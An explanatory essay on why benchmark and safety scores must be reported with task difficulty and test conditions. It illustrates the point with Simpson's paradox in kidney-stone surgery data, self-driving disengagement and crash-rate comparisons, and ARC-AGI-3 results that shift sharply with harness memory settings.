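# Why benchmark scores must be reported with the difficulty and conditions of the test

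## What a score contains, and how difficulty can reverse a ranking

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes benchmarks as standardized tests. Each system gets the same questions, a grader marks the answers, and the result is a single number. In 2012 a neural network easily beat the other programs at classifying the pictures in a benchmark called ImageNet, and its success started the boom in deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems. Developers now publish scores with almost every new model, and readers use them to judge which system is better and how far AI has come.

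A score of 80% depends on the system, the tasks it was given, and the conditions it worked under. The tasks and conditions together make up the scenario. The scenario context is the information about them that a reader needs to interpret the score. The metric is the rule that turns results into a number, such as the share of tasks solved or, for a self-driving car, crashes per million miles.

Conditions matter a great deal for agents, which are systems that act over many steps to complete a task. An agent is usually a language model with tools, and it might read a program's files, edit them, run the tests and try again. The software around the model, called the harness or scaffold, supplies the tools, memory, instructions and stopping rules. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that anyone who tests an agent is testing the harness and the model together. Other conditions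 include time limits, spending limits and, for many models, a reasoning-effort setting that controls how much reasoning they do before they answer.

The difficulty of a task is how likely a stated reference group is to fail it, or how long the task takes that group. The group could be schoolchildren, professional programmers or a set of other AI models, and the choice affects how difficult the task is rated.

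### A score as a weighted average

Suppose a tester sorts the tasks of a benchmark by difficulty. Write w_d for the share of tasks at difficulty level d, and p_d for the system's success rate at that level. The overall score is then

S = Σ w_d · p_d

where the sum runs over all the levels and the shares add up to 1. The success rates describe the system under the given conditions. The shares, which make up the task mix, describe the test.

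A hypothetical agent solves 90% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones. On a test with 80% easy tasks, it scores 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%. On a test with 20% easy tasks, it scores 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 40% = 50%. Its success rate at each difficulty, p_d, is the same on both tests. Whoever picks the tasks can set its score anywhere from 40% to 90% by changing the mix of easy and hard ones.

Very different sets of success rates can also average to the same S. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) trained five models, each on mathematics problems from a single difficulty level, and tested every model on all five levels. The models looked about equally capable on average, and their differences appeared only when the results were separated by level.

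### The kidney stones

The best-known example of a task mix distorting a comparison comes from medicine. *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi by open surgery, percutaneous nephrolithotomy* (Charig, Webb and colleagues, 1986) counted a kidney stone treatment as successful if, after three months, the stones were gone or smaller than 2 mm. Open surgery succeeded in 273 of 350 patients (78%). Percutaneous nephrolithotomy, a keyhole operation through a small puncture, succeeded in 289 of 350 (83%). Keyhole surgery is also much easier on the patient, so on these totals it looks like the better choice.

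Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, use the same study to explain confounding, and set out its results by the size of the stone:

| | Small stones | Large stones | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open surgery | 81/87 (93%) | 192/263 (73%) | 273/350 (78%) |
| Keyhole surgery | 234/270 (87%) | 55/80 (69%) | 289/350 (83%) |

Open surgery had the higher success rate on both small and large stones, but the lower success rate overall.

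There is no arithmetical trick here, only different weights. Of the open-surgery patients, 75% had large stones, against 23% of the keyhole patients. Put into the formula:

- open surgery: 0.249 × 93.1 + 0.751 × 73.0 = 78.0%
- keyhole surgery: 0.771 × 86.7 + 0.229 × 68.8 = 82.6%

*Confounding*, an essay on Léon Bottou's website, explains that the doctors tried to spare patients the risks of a major operation unless the stones were very large. They therefore used keyhole surgery for the easier cases. Stone size is a confound, a factor other than the quality of the treatment that differs between the two groups and affects the results.

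If open surgery had kept its success rate at each level of difficulty but treated the keyhole group's easier mix of patients, it would have succeeded in 88.5% of cases instead of 78.0%. The easier mix was therefore worth about 10.5 points. On that mix, keyhole surgery did 5.9 points worse than open surgery would have, which leaves keyhole surgery's 4.6-point lead in the totals.

Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox, after a 1951 paper by Edward Simpson, though Bonovas and Piovani (2023), in *Simpson's Paradox in Clinical Research*, trace the observation back to Karl Pearson in 1899 and Udny Yule in 1903. They attribute it to an overlooked confounding variable that is unevenly allocated. With two difficulty levels, under the formula, a reversal can occur only if the better option's success rate on hard cases (here 73%) is lower than the weaker option's rate on easy cases (here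 87%). Difficulty must therefore matter more than the choice between the options. This is common in AI testing, where one program may solve nearly all of a benchmark's easy tasks and almost none of its hard ones.

### The same reversal with two AI agents

The numbers in the next table are invented. Two agents each attempt 100 programming tasks, but the two sets of tasks are different.

| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Reported score | Score on a half-and-half mix |
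|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 18/20 (90%) | 32/80 (40%) | 50% | 65% |
| Agent B | 64/80 (80%) | 6/20 (30%) | 70% | 55% |

A reader who sees only the reported scores will pick agent B, even though it is worse at both easy and hard tasks.

The last column gives corrected scores, which apply each agent's success rates to the same mix of half easy and half hard tasks. Agent A scores 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 40 = 65%, and agent B scores 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 30 = 55%. The same correction works for the kidney-stone data. Of all 700 patients, 357 (51%) had small stones and 343 (49%) had large ones. Applying those shares to both treatments gives success rates of 83.3% for open surgery and 77.9% for keyhole surgery.

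The corrected figures are still estimates. Only 80 keyhole patients had large stones, so their true success rate could plausibly be ten points higher or lower than the 69% in the table. The corrected gap of 5.4 points has a 95% margin of error of roughly 6.6 points either way. The counts are too small to call open surgery "clearly better" in both groups, as *Causal Inference in medicine and in health policy, a summary* (2021) does, but they are enough to explain away keyhole surgery's lead.

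### What the correction needs, and when it fails

The correction needs results by difficulty level, so an overall score alone is not enough. Both systems must also have attempted a fair number of tasks at every level. If agent B had never attempted a hard task, any success rate the formula used for it on hard tasks would be a guess.

The same problem arises in *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026), which covers 7,156 pull requests by five coding agents. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which the people in charge of the program accept or reject. They accepted 82.1% of the agents' changes to documentation but only 66.1% of new features, and the agents did different mixes of tasks. New features made up 52.5% of Claude Code's pull requests, while bug fixes made up an unusually large share of GitHub Copilot's, at 41.6%. Comparing the agents within each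 type of task would address this, but Claude Code had only 139 pull requests, and none for one type of task.

Splitting the results by task type reversed one comparison. OpenAI's Codex had an overall acceptance rate of 77.9%, against 61.6% for Devin, an agent from the company Cognition, but Devin led by 64.7% to 59.6% on pull requests for software tests. This reversal is weak evidence because the difference did not pass the paper's threshold for statistical significance. On bug fixes, Codex led by 83.0% to 45.6%, a gap far too wide for differences in workload to explain. That 37-point gap between two agents on the same type of task is more than twice the gap between documentation and features, although Pinna and colleagues call task type a "dominant factor". The overall ranking of Codex and Devin was probably right.

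Even when results are reported by level and there is plenty of overlap, the levels may be the wrong ones. The essay *Confounding* raises the possibility that experienced surgeons were available for some operations and not for others. If so, surgeon experience could have influenced both the choice of treatment and its outcome, and nobody can say whether accounting for it would reverse the conclusion again. Bottou and colleagues warn that splitting the data gives a trustworthy answer only if the analyst has accounted for every confounding variable, and that the main problem is the unknown ones.

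*Beyond Simpson's Paradox* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of this from AI agents. It compares pull requests that credited a co-author, usually a human, with purely autonomous ones, using the collection of 33,596 from which Pinna and colleagues drew their smaller sample. Overall, 53.8% of the co-authored pull requests were accepted, against 79.8% of the autonomous ones. Within four of the five agents, however, the co-authored ones were accepted more often, by 41.2 percentage points for Copilot and 33.5 for Devin. The identity of the agent confounded the overall comparison, because almost two thirds of the pull requests came from Codex, which had a high acceptance rate and hardly ever credited a co-author.

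The first correction reversed the conclusion and seemed to support putting a human on every pull request, but the reversed conclusion was not reliable either. When Yu and colleagues compared pull requests within the same software project, the advantage of human involvement shrank from 33.5 points to 1.6 for Devin. For Copilot, it held up until they looked at how finished the work was. More than half of Copilot's autonomous pull requests were drafts with "work in progress" in the title, and most consisted of a single saved change. Among pull requests with more than one saved change, the advantage for Copilot fell to 4.8 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Only 38 autonomous Copilot pull requests were left in that comparison, so there could still be a moderate benefit.

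Reweighting also assumes that success rates stay the same when the mix changes. *Confounding* states this assumption explicitly for the surgical case, but it can fail for AI agents. If an agent has one budget for a whole batch of tasks, a batch with more hard tasks leaves less money for each task, so the success rates fall along with the share of easy tasks.

Sometimes no mix of easy and hard tasks is neutral. Open surgery led at both levels, so it wins under any mix applied to both treatments. But suppose agent C solves 95% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, while agent A solves 90% and 40%. If half the tasks are easy, A wins by 65% to 57.5%. If 80% are easy, they tie, and if 90% are easy, C wins by 87.5% to 85%. Which agent is better depends on the work someone wants done. Rankings can also change with subject matter. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) compared openly available models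 and found that 29.5% of model pairs swapped places between science questions and questions on art and sports.

In medicine, the general way to deal with confounding is to assign patients to treatments at random. AI testers have a better option because they can give every system the same tasks, so the task mix cannot differ, whereas a surgeon can't operate on the same kidney stone twice. The reweighting is for cases where the systems weren't all given the same tasks, as with records from everyday use or scores from different test sets.

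### Hard for whom?

All of this assumes that someone has sorted the tasks into easy and hard. People usually do the sorting, and what is hard for people often differs from what is hard for a machine.

*Towards Difficulty-Aware Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, van den Elzen and Vilanova, 2025) examined an image classifier on 10,000 small pictures, each also labelled by about 50 people. The classifier mislabelled some pictures that people found easy. It got several pictures of airplanes wrong, and in two of them it seems to have mistaken the vapour trail for part of a bird or for the branch a bird was sitting on.

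Language models show the same mismatch. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) estimated how hard questions were for language models from many models' right and wrong answers, and compared this with human measures such as experts' ratings. The two had little or no positive correlation on most datasets, and on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, the correlation was mostly absent or negative. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), which examined the grading of short written answers, found that the items human graders disagreed on were not reliably the ones models had trouble with. Graders disagree when the marking scheme is vague, whereas models often have trouble with children's spelling.

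In competition mathematics, problems that people rate as harder do tend to be harder for models, though with many exceptions. *RIDE* (2025) found a correlation of about −0.52 between human difficulty ratings and model accuracy, where −1 would mean that accuracy fell in exact step with the ratings. The agreement may be stronger here than in other fields, because a problem that needs a longer chain of reasoning gives both people and models more chances to go wrong.

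Asking a model to guess what people find hard doesn't solve the problem either. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) tried this with exam questions. GPT-5's predictions had a correlation of 0.34 with the real difficulty for students, compared with 0.44 for the older GPT-4.1. The models' predictions matched one another more closely than they matched the real difficulty. Both models are now old, but the paper found no steady improvement with scale.

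Correcting scores to a common task mix can leave the confound in place if humans labeled the difficulty. Two test sets might each contain 30% "hard" tasks by human rating while one is far harder for a language model. Failure rates among other models are a better guide for comparing models, and some statistical models, including one from the US standards institute NIST, estimate difficulty from such results. But a difficulty scale based on model results goes out of date as models improve. It can also make a defective task look difficult. Anthropic warns that when a leading model fails a task on all of many attempts, the most likely explanation is that the task is broken. Human difficulty remains more useful for readers who want to know what work a system could take over. Either scale is defensible as long as the tester states the reference group.

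### Three faults, and two versions of the claim

As in the kidney-stone example, a comparison of two scores can mislead because the tasks differed in difficulty. In the formula, this difference appears in the weights.

A comparison of scores can also go wrong because the test conditions differed. The success rate p_d depends on these conditions as well as on the model. With a better harness, more reasoning effort or more time, the same model may solve more tasks at every difficulty level, much as a student does better in an open-book exam. Reweighting can't correct for this because the data don't show how the other system would have done under the same conditions, so the test has to be run again.

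The London doctors steered patients towards keyhole surgery for medical reasons, but a developer who already knows the results can deliberately choose a test that makes its agent look good. The maker of agent C can publish a test in which 90% of the tasks are easy, the maker of agent A can publish one with an even split, and each can truthfully report a win. Developers can choose test conditions in the same way. This is a form of gaming, which means raising a score without raising the ability that readers take the score to measure. It's harder to correct than an accidental difference because the developer holds the evidence that would expose it, which is the tests and settings it tried and left out.

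A like-for-like comparison uses the same tasks and conditions, or corrects for the differences. The strong version of the claim is that a score reported without the information needed for such a comparison means nothing. The weak version is that it supports only limited comparisons, for example between two systems that the same tester ran on the same tasks with the same settings.

The formula already gives some reason to doubt the strong version. If a system scores 100%, it solved every task, so the mix of tasks doesn't affect the score. A score well above zero shows that the system can do at least some of the tasks under some conditions, which readers may not have known. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, the subject of Quanta Magazine's article, thinks that benchmarks are fundamentally broken but have driven progress anyway, which would be strange if their scores had carried no information.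 Defending the strong version would require showing that a bare score misleads even a reader who asks only which of two systems did better. The weak version requires only cases in which the missing context would have changed a careful reader's conclusion.

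## Self-driving cars: miles between interventions and crashes per mile

For about ten years, the usual public score for a self-driving car was the average distance it drove before a human had to take over. Each company chose its own roads, hours and weather, and therefore its own mix of driving tasks. Each also decided which takeovers to count.

The figures for miles between interventions came from yearly reports to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). Each company with a permit to test self-driving cars on the state's public roads had to report its self-driven miles and its "disengagements". Hawkins's *California's self-driving car reports are imperfect, but they're better than nothing* quotes the DMV's definition, which counts a disengagement when the car drops out of autonomous mode because its technology has failed, or when the test driver has to take control immediately for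 safety. The score is miles divided by disengagements, and a higher score looks better.

Claims Journal called the reports the only standardized measure of the technology available to the American public, and the press used them to rank companies. Waymo belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Cruise belonged to General Motors.

| Miles per disengagement | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 11,017 | 13,219 |
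| Cruise | 5,205 | 12,221 |
| Apple | about 1.15 | 118 |

*Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (Crowe, 2021) called the two companies "the leaders in the clubhouse" after the 2020 figures put Waymo at 29,945 miles per intervention and Cruise at 28,520. A DMV spokesman had already said of the 2019 reports that they "are not intended to compare one company with another". In a blog post about its 2018 figure, Waymo wrote that a lower rate of interventions "shows that our cars are getting better". A year later, with Cruise close behind, Waymo posted that the metric gave no relevant insight into what its system could do and did not distinguish it from its competitors.

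### What counts as a takeover

Apple changed its definition of a disengagement in the middle of 2018, and MacRumors' *Apple's Self-Driving Car Performance May Not Be So Bad After All* (2019) gives the counts under both definitions. Between April 2017 and June 2018, Apple reported every takeover by the driver or the software, which came to 76,557 in 24,604 miles, or about three per mile. From July 2018 it reported only "important disengagements", those that might have led to a crash or a traffic violation, which came to 28 in 56,135 miles, or one every 2,005 miles. The cars may have improved that summer, but surely not enough to explain a roughly 6,000-fold drop in the reported rate.

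The 1.15 miles in the table mixes the two counts, which makes Apple's 118 miles in 2019 look like a hundredfold improvement. But 118 miles is a seventeenfold decline from the 2,005 miles of late 2018. Apple had also cut its testing from almost 80,000 miles to 7,544, as Fortune (2021) reported, and may therefore have been driving on different roads, so neither trend is reliable.

Waymo's drivers took control many thousands of times a year, according to Harris in *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars*. The company then simulated what the car would have done without the driver's intervention, and reported only the cases where it would have done something unsafe. For 2016, that left 124 disengagements in 635,868 miles, while Bosch reported more than 1,400 in 983 miles. The consultant Brad Templeton defends the simulations in Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019),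 because companies train their safety drivers to take over whenever they feel uneasy, often when there is no need. This seems like sound engineering, but if Bosch did no such filtering, the two scores measured different things, and Harris warns against reading the gap as a difference in safety.

Cruise did not count one intervention that most people probably would have. One of its cars ran a red light in San Francisco after the safety driver took over to avoid blocking a crosswalk. According to Hawkins, Cruise reasoned that the driver had not taken over out of concern for safety and that the technology had not failed.

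The score also depends on how readily the test driver intervenes. Chris Urmson, who ran Google's self-driving team before heading the rival company Aurora, told Claims Journal that judging companies by disengagements puts pressure on test drivers when they decide whether to step in. He gave no example of a company telling its drivers to hold back.

Cruise reported the two halves of 2019 separately. It drove 7,635 miles per disengagement in the first half, and its totals for the year imply about 20,000 in the second. According to VentureBeat, the company credited the improvement to a combination of upgrades and revamped testing procedures. An outsider can't tell how much of it came from better software and how much from new procedures. Drivers can also raise the score by holding back from intervening, but this is dangerous because they may wait too long for the car to recover.

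### Which roads, and why the cars were there

In 2016 Ford tested its cars on Interstate 10, the highway from Los Angeles to the Arizona border, and reported three disengagements in 590 miles. Mercedes-Benz tested only on city streets and reported about one every two miles. Both figures appear in Consumer Watchdog's *In The Self Driving Car Race, Waymo Looks To Be Way Out In Front*. The rates differ by a factor of about a hundred. Reweighting can't show how much of the difference is due to the roads, because neither company drove on the other's kind of road.

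A company could deliberately improve its reported disengagement rate by choosing easier roads. The self-driving expert Bryant Walker Smith, quoted in Stanford CIS's *Disengagements and the race for self-driving supremacy*, said that to look better he would do "a ton of easy freeway miles in California" and his real testing elsewhere. Arizona and Florida, two popular places for testing, did not require disengagement reports.

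Tesla's figures were also misleading, though not by design. In 2016 it reported 182 disengagements in 550 miles, or one every three miles, almost all of them on wet roads. According to Consumer Watchdog, Tesla drove 96% of those miles over three rainy days in October, mainly to film advertisements. With so few dry miles, almost any disengagement was bound to happen on a wet road, so that pattern isn't evidence that the cars couldn't handle rain. In 2019 Tesla reported no disengagements, but its report covered only a single 12-mile trip.

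Other companies also used their permits for different purposes. Only Waymo and Cruise had large, general testing programs in 2016. Walker Smith told Harris that the companies with few miles and many disengagements were probably sending engineers out occasionally to collect data for a particular project. Their high disengagement rates might just mean that the engineers had sought out situations the cars were likely to handle badly.

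### Cruise's minute and Waymo's hour

Cruise did all its California testing in San Francisco, while Waymo did much of its own around suburban Mountain View. In 2017 Cruise's co-founder Kyle Vogt wrote that a minute of testing in San Francisco was about as valuable as an hour in the suburbs. Cruise had an interest in saying so, because it was behind in the ranking and a large allowance for difficulty would have put it ahead.

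Government Technology's *SF Traffic May Actually Benefit Self-Driving Car Testing* reports some evidence that Vogt published. Per 1,000 miles, Cruise's cars changed lanes 772 times in San Francisco and 143 times in the suburbs of Phoenix, or 5.4 times as often. They pulled into the opposing lane to pass something 422 times in San Francisco and 17 times in the suburbs, or 25 times as often. DeBord's *GM is testing its autonomous cars* quotes Vogt's most extreme figure, that challenging situations came up to 46 times more often in San Francisco than at other test sites. The 60 to 1 ratio implied by a minute and an hour is higher than any of these. It was also a claim about how much the engineers learned, not how often the car failed.

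Still, Waymo's score in 2018 was only 2.1 times Cruise's, so Cruise had the better system if its miles were more than 2.1 times as likely as Waymo's to cause a disengagement. That ratio is far below 60, and the lane-change figures make it quite plausible. They don't establish it, because Waymo also drove some of its miles in San Francisco and the two companies counted takeovers differently.

The name of a city describes the difficulty of driving there only crudely. Fortune (2022) reported that when Cruise began carrying passengers in San Francisco, the DMV let it run the service only from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m., below 30 miles per hour and not in heavy rain or fog. Driving under those limits had little in common with driving in San Francisco at rush hour.

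### What replaced the reports

California dropped disengagement reporting in the rules it adopted on April 28, 2026. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says the reports did not provide "meaningful safety insights" because they included precautionary and routine takeovers. Companies must now report a takeover only when a malfunction keeps the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. The rules also require them to report stranded vehicles, hard braking and miles traveled, and expand the reporting of collisions, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

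The industry had lobbied for the change and opposed expanding the old reports. Years earlier, the transportation lawyer Jim McPherson had told Claims Journal that some of the companies' objections were valid but others came across as "disingenuous", because the companies weren't explaining their disengagements properly. The new count should contain fewer false alarms, but each company still decides what counts as a malfunction, and the number still depends on where its cars drove.

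### How the choice of roads moves a crash rate

Crashes per million miles seems a more reliable metric than miles between interventions, because a crash is less open to interpretation than a nervous test driver's decision to intervene. But it still depends on exposure, which is how much and what kind of driving a vehicle does. A fair comparison has to match exposure, for example by place and type of road.

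Templeton's rough figures for American drivers show why crash rates must be reported with the type of road. There is about one death per 80 million miles of all driving, but one per 180 million miles on highways, or 12.5 and 5.6 deaths per billion miles. If a third of all miles are on highways, the rate on other roads must be about 16 per billion, since 1/3 × 5.6 + 2/3 × 16 ≈ 12.5.

Now imagine a driving system exactly as safe as a human on each type of road, whose owners use it on highways for 90% of their miles. Its death rate is

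0.9 × 5.6 + 0.1 × 16 = 6.6 per billion miles,

which is 47% below the national average, although the system is no safer than a human anywhere. Even a system that killed 50% more people per mile than human drivers on every type of road would come out at 9.9, still 21% below the average. The remedy is to apply both sets of rates to a common mix, as with the kidney stones.

Tesla's safety reports compare the miles its cars travel between crashes with driver assistance on to a US average, but the conditions differ. People use driver assistance disproportionately on highways. Teslas are also newer than the average American car, and newer cars are more likely to have features such as automatic emergency braking. A human also supervises the software, so the figure measures the two together. Electrek's *Waymo is 2/3 safer than a human driver, says IIHS* notes that Tesla does not submit its numbers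 to independent scrutiny. Unless crashes and miles are separated by type of road, outsiders can't correct for the difference in roads, and the advantage Tesla reports could be real, exaggerated or absent.

### Waymo against human drivers

In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, published a comparison of Waymo's cars and human drivers that matched them by place and type of road. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) covered Waymo's cars with no driver on board in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. The data on human drivers came from police-reported crashes and federal mileage estimates for the same urban areas, in the years when Waymo was driving there. The comparison left out interstates and freeways, which Waymo's driverless cars did not yet use.

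Deciding what to count as a crash was hard because federal rules made self-driving companies report almost any contact, while human drivers fail to report about half of all crashes to the police. The three researchers read the descriptions of 736 incidents from all companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one, ignoring the cost of damaged sensors. They kept 22%, including the doubtful cases. Of the incidents they kept, 64 involved Waymo's driverless cars.

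| | Waymo's miles (millions) | Waymo's crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All four | 50.0 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

The overall gap has a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%, but changing the definition of a crash can move it far more than that. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 reported incidents on public roads. Counting all of them gives 7.4 per million miles, 83% above the human rate, while counting only the 25 that the researchers were confident about gives 0.5, 88% below it. The researchers sensibly chose a count between these two, and police had been involved in 68% of the incidents they marked as reportable, compared with 16% of those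 they rejected. But their count depends on their judgment of short and often partly censored descriptions.

Austin's result means very little because it depends on so few crashes. Waymo had two there in 555,000 miles, compared with the 1.9 that human drivers would have had. With one crash fewer, Waymo's rate would have been 48% lower than the human one. San Francisco's 35% reduction is also uncertain, because 25 crashes are compatible with a rate anywhere from about 4% to 56% lower than that of human drivers. The absence of deaths is weak evidence too, since human drivers would have had only about one fatal crash in 50 million miles.

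The overall human rate also reflects a different mix of cities from Waymo's. Waymo drove 32% of its miles in the San Francisco area, where human drivers have the lowest crash rate, but only 12% of the human miles were there. Applying the human rates to Waymo's mix of cities gives 3.84 crashes per million miles and a gap of 67%, or 69% when the miles are also matched by year. The headline figure therefore holds up well after this correction.

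Other differences are harder to correct. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour or less, against 8% of the human ones. Electrek suggests that slower streets could be lowering Waymo's crash rate, but nobody has the mileage by speed limit needed to check. The San Francisco comparison may instead make Waymo look worse, because Waymo stayed mostly within the city while the human figures include Oakland and other surrounding areas. If Vogt was right that dense streets are harder, the human crash rate there is too low. In Phoenix, the threshold for reporting damage to the police was $300 instead of $1,000, which would raise the human rate.

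The comparison also depends on the time of day. Waymo (2026) found that the human risk of a fatal crash rises sharply late at night and at weekends, and attributed this to fatigue, darkness and impaired driving. Teoh and colleagues could not match the human and Waymo crashes by hour, and 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, against 27% of the human ones. Matching by hour would presumably raise the human baseline, but part of that increase would come from drivers being drunk or tired, which a robotaxi cannot be. The roads themselves may be easier at 3 a.m., which is why regulators confined Cruise to those hours.

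Even so, Waymo's miles could explain the whole gap only if they were more than three times as easy as the human ones, and average human crash rates in the four areas differ by less than a factor of two. Waymo probably did crash less than the average driver in these places, though its lead in San Francisco is less certain.

Critics mostly accepted the result but objected to the comparison. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) argues that "safer than humans" is a poor standard, and that a study of collisions leaves out cars that park in bike lanes, pass school buses or block emergency vehicles. Electrek would rather compare robotaxis with people driving as well as they can than with an average that includes drunk drivers. Teoh and colleagues regard both comparisons as legitimate, and the two comparisons answer different questions. Someone deciding whether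 to replace a typical taxi ride needs a comparison with the average taxi driver, who is probably sober.

The 81% reduction in injury crashes requires more careful interpretation than the 68% figure. In 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes, the car was empty, so there was nobody inside to injure. That benefits the public if the empty trips don't add traffic, but it isn't evidence of better driving.

These findings cannot be extended to Waymo's competitors. The researchers also found 41 reportable crashes of driverless Cruise cars, but Waymo was the only company to volunteer the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). California's new rules require mileage data, which should close that gap in one state.

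## ARC-AGI-3: one model, two test setups, 62.7% and 99.9%

Test conditions can change a score even when every AI model gets the same tasks. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one run and 99.9% in another on the same 55 puzzle games. The main difference was how much the harness let the model remember from one move to the next.

The games belong to ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which the foundation defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently. The technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes games in which the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player isn't told the rules or the goal. Each game has several levels, starting with an easy one, and later levels combine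 what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols so that general knowledge would help as little as possible.

Anyone can play the 25 public games. ARC Prize uses another 55, the semi-private set, to score commercial models, and keeps the last 55 for its own competition. The public games are deliberately easier for both people and AI.

### How the score works, and why the average person gets 48%

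On each level, the score compares the number of actions the player took, a, with a human baseline, h:

level score = min(1.15, h/a)²

If the baseline is 10 actions and a model takes 20, it scores (10/20)² = 25%. If it takes 100, it scores 1%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking longer doesn't lower a model's score. An unfinished level scores zero.

Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1/15, 2/15 and so on up to 5/15, so a player who matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15 = 40%. Beating the baseline earns a little extra credit, which can make up for a slow level but can't raise a game's score above 100%. The benchmark score is the average of all the game scores.

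ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates, from ARC Prize's own gameplay logs, that the average human tester scored 48%. Both figures can be right because ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize accepted it if at least two of them finished every level. As many as eight of the ten may therefore have failed a game that counts as solvable by humans.

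The baseline is demanding too. It is roughly the median number of actions among people who finished the level, so it excludes those who got stuck, and about half of those who finished used more actions. Someone who completes every level with 40% more actions than the baseline scores only 1/1.4² ≈ 51%.

A chart that puts "human" at 100% compares models with a good player. A model that scored 48% would do about as well as the average tester.

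In the spring of 2026 no model came close to that. The best score at launch was 0.5%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recordings of two later models, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%. The models often identified what a single key did but not the rule behind it, or mistook the game for Tetris or Breakout. Sometimes they finished a level without working out why, then applied the wrong theory to the next one.

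Those failures look like failures of reasoning, and some of them surely were. But the models were also playing with a poor memory.

### What the official harness threw away

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July 2026. This puzzled the company because the model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished the video game Pokémon FireRed. Its staff looked at the model's attempts and found two problems in the harness.

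Sol reasoned in private before each move, and the harness discarded that reasoning after the move. Sol could still see its past moves and the brief notes it had written alongside them, but not the plans and guesses that had led to those moves, so it had to work out the game again every turn.

The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A screen has 64 × 64 = 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, only about 42 screens fit. One level of one public game takes around 50 actions, so the start of the level could drop out of the visible history before the player reached the end.

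OpenAI then ran the games through its Responses API, the interface it recommends to outside developers, with two settings switched on. One keeps the model's private reasoning in the conversation. The other, compaction, summarizes old material instead of deleting it when the conversation gets too long. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many output tokens, the chunks of generated text that developers pay for. It reasoned less before each move because it no longer had to reinterpret the game. OpenAI gives no separate scores for the two settings, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

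With these settings, Sol scored about ten points below OpenAI's estimate for the average person. A reader who knew only that humans solve every game and Sol scores 7.8% would have assumed a gap of 92 points.

The 7.8% and 38.3% are not directly comparable, however, because the first comes from the semi-private games and the second from the public ones. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, gives Sol's official scores on both sets, 7.78% on the semi-private and 13.33% on the public. The fivefold increase from 7.8% to 38.3% therefore combines a factor of about 1.7 from the easier games with a factor of about 2.9 from the new settings. OpenAI's "tripled" refers only to the second factor and is a fair description of it.

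The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* made this kind of comparison when it said that Sol's 38.3% beat the 30.2% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The Opus 5 score, like all of ARC Prize's official scores, comes from the semi-private games. If the two settings had helped Sol by the same factor on those games, it would have scored about 22%, below Opus 5. That is only a guess, and Opus 5 was also at a disadvantage, because ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) says that a short testing window left time to run it only at high reasoning effort, not at the maximum. These scores therefore can't establish which model was better at the games.

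### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize tested it both ways. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter preserves private reasoning between moves and compacts long conversations, much as OpenAI had done in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results on the semi-private games at six levels of reasoning effort. The costs here are rounded to the nearest hundred dollars:

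| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
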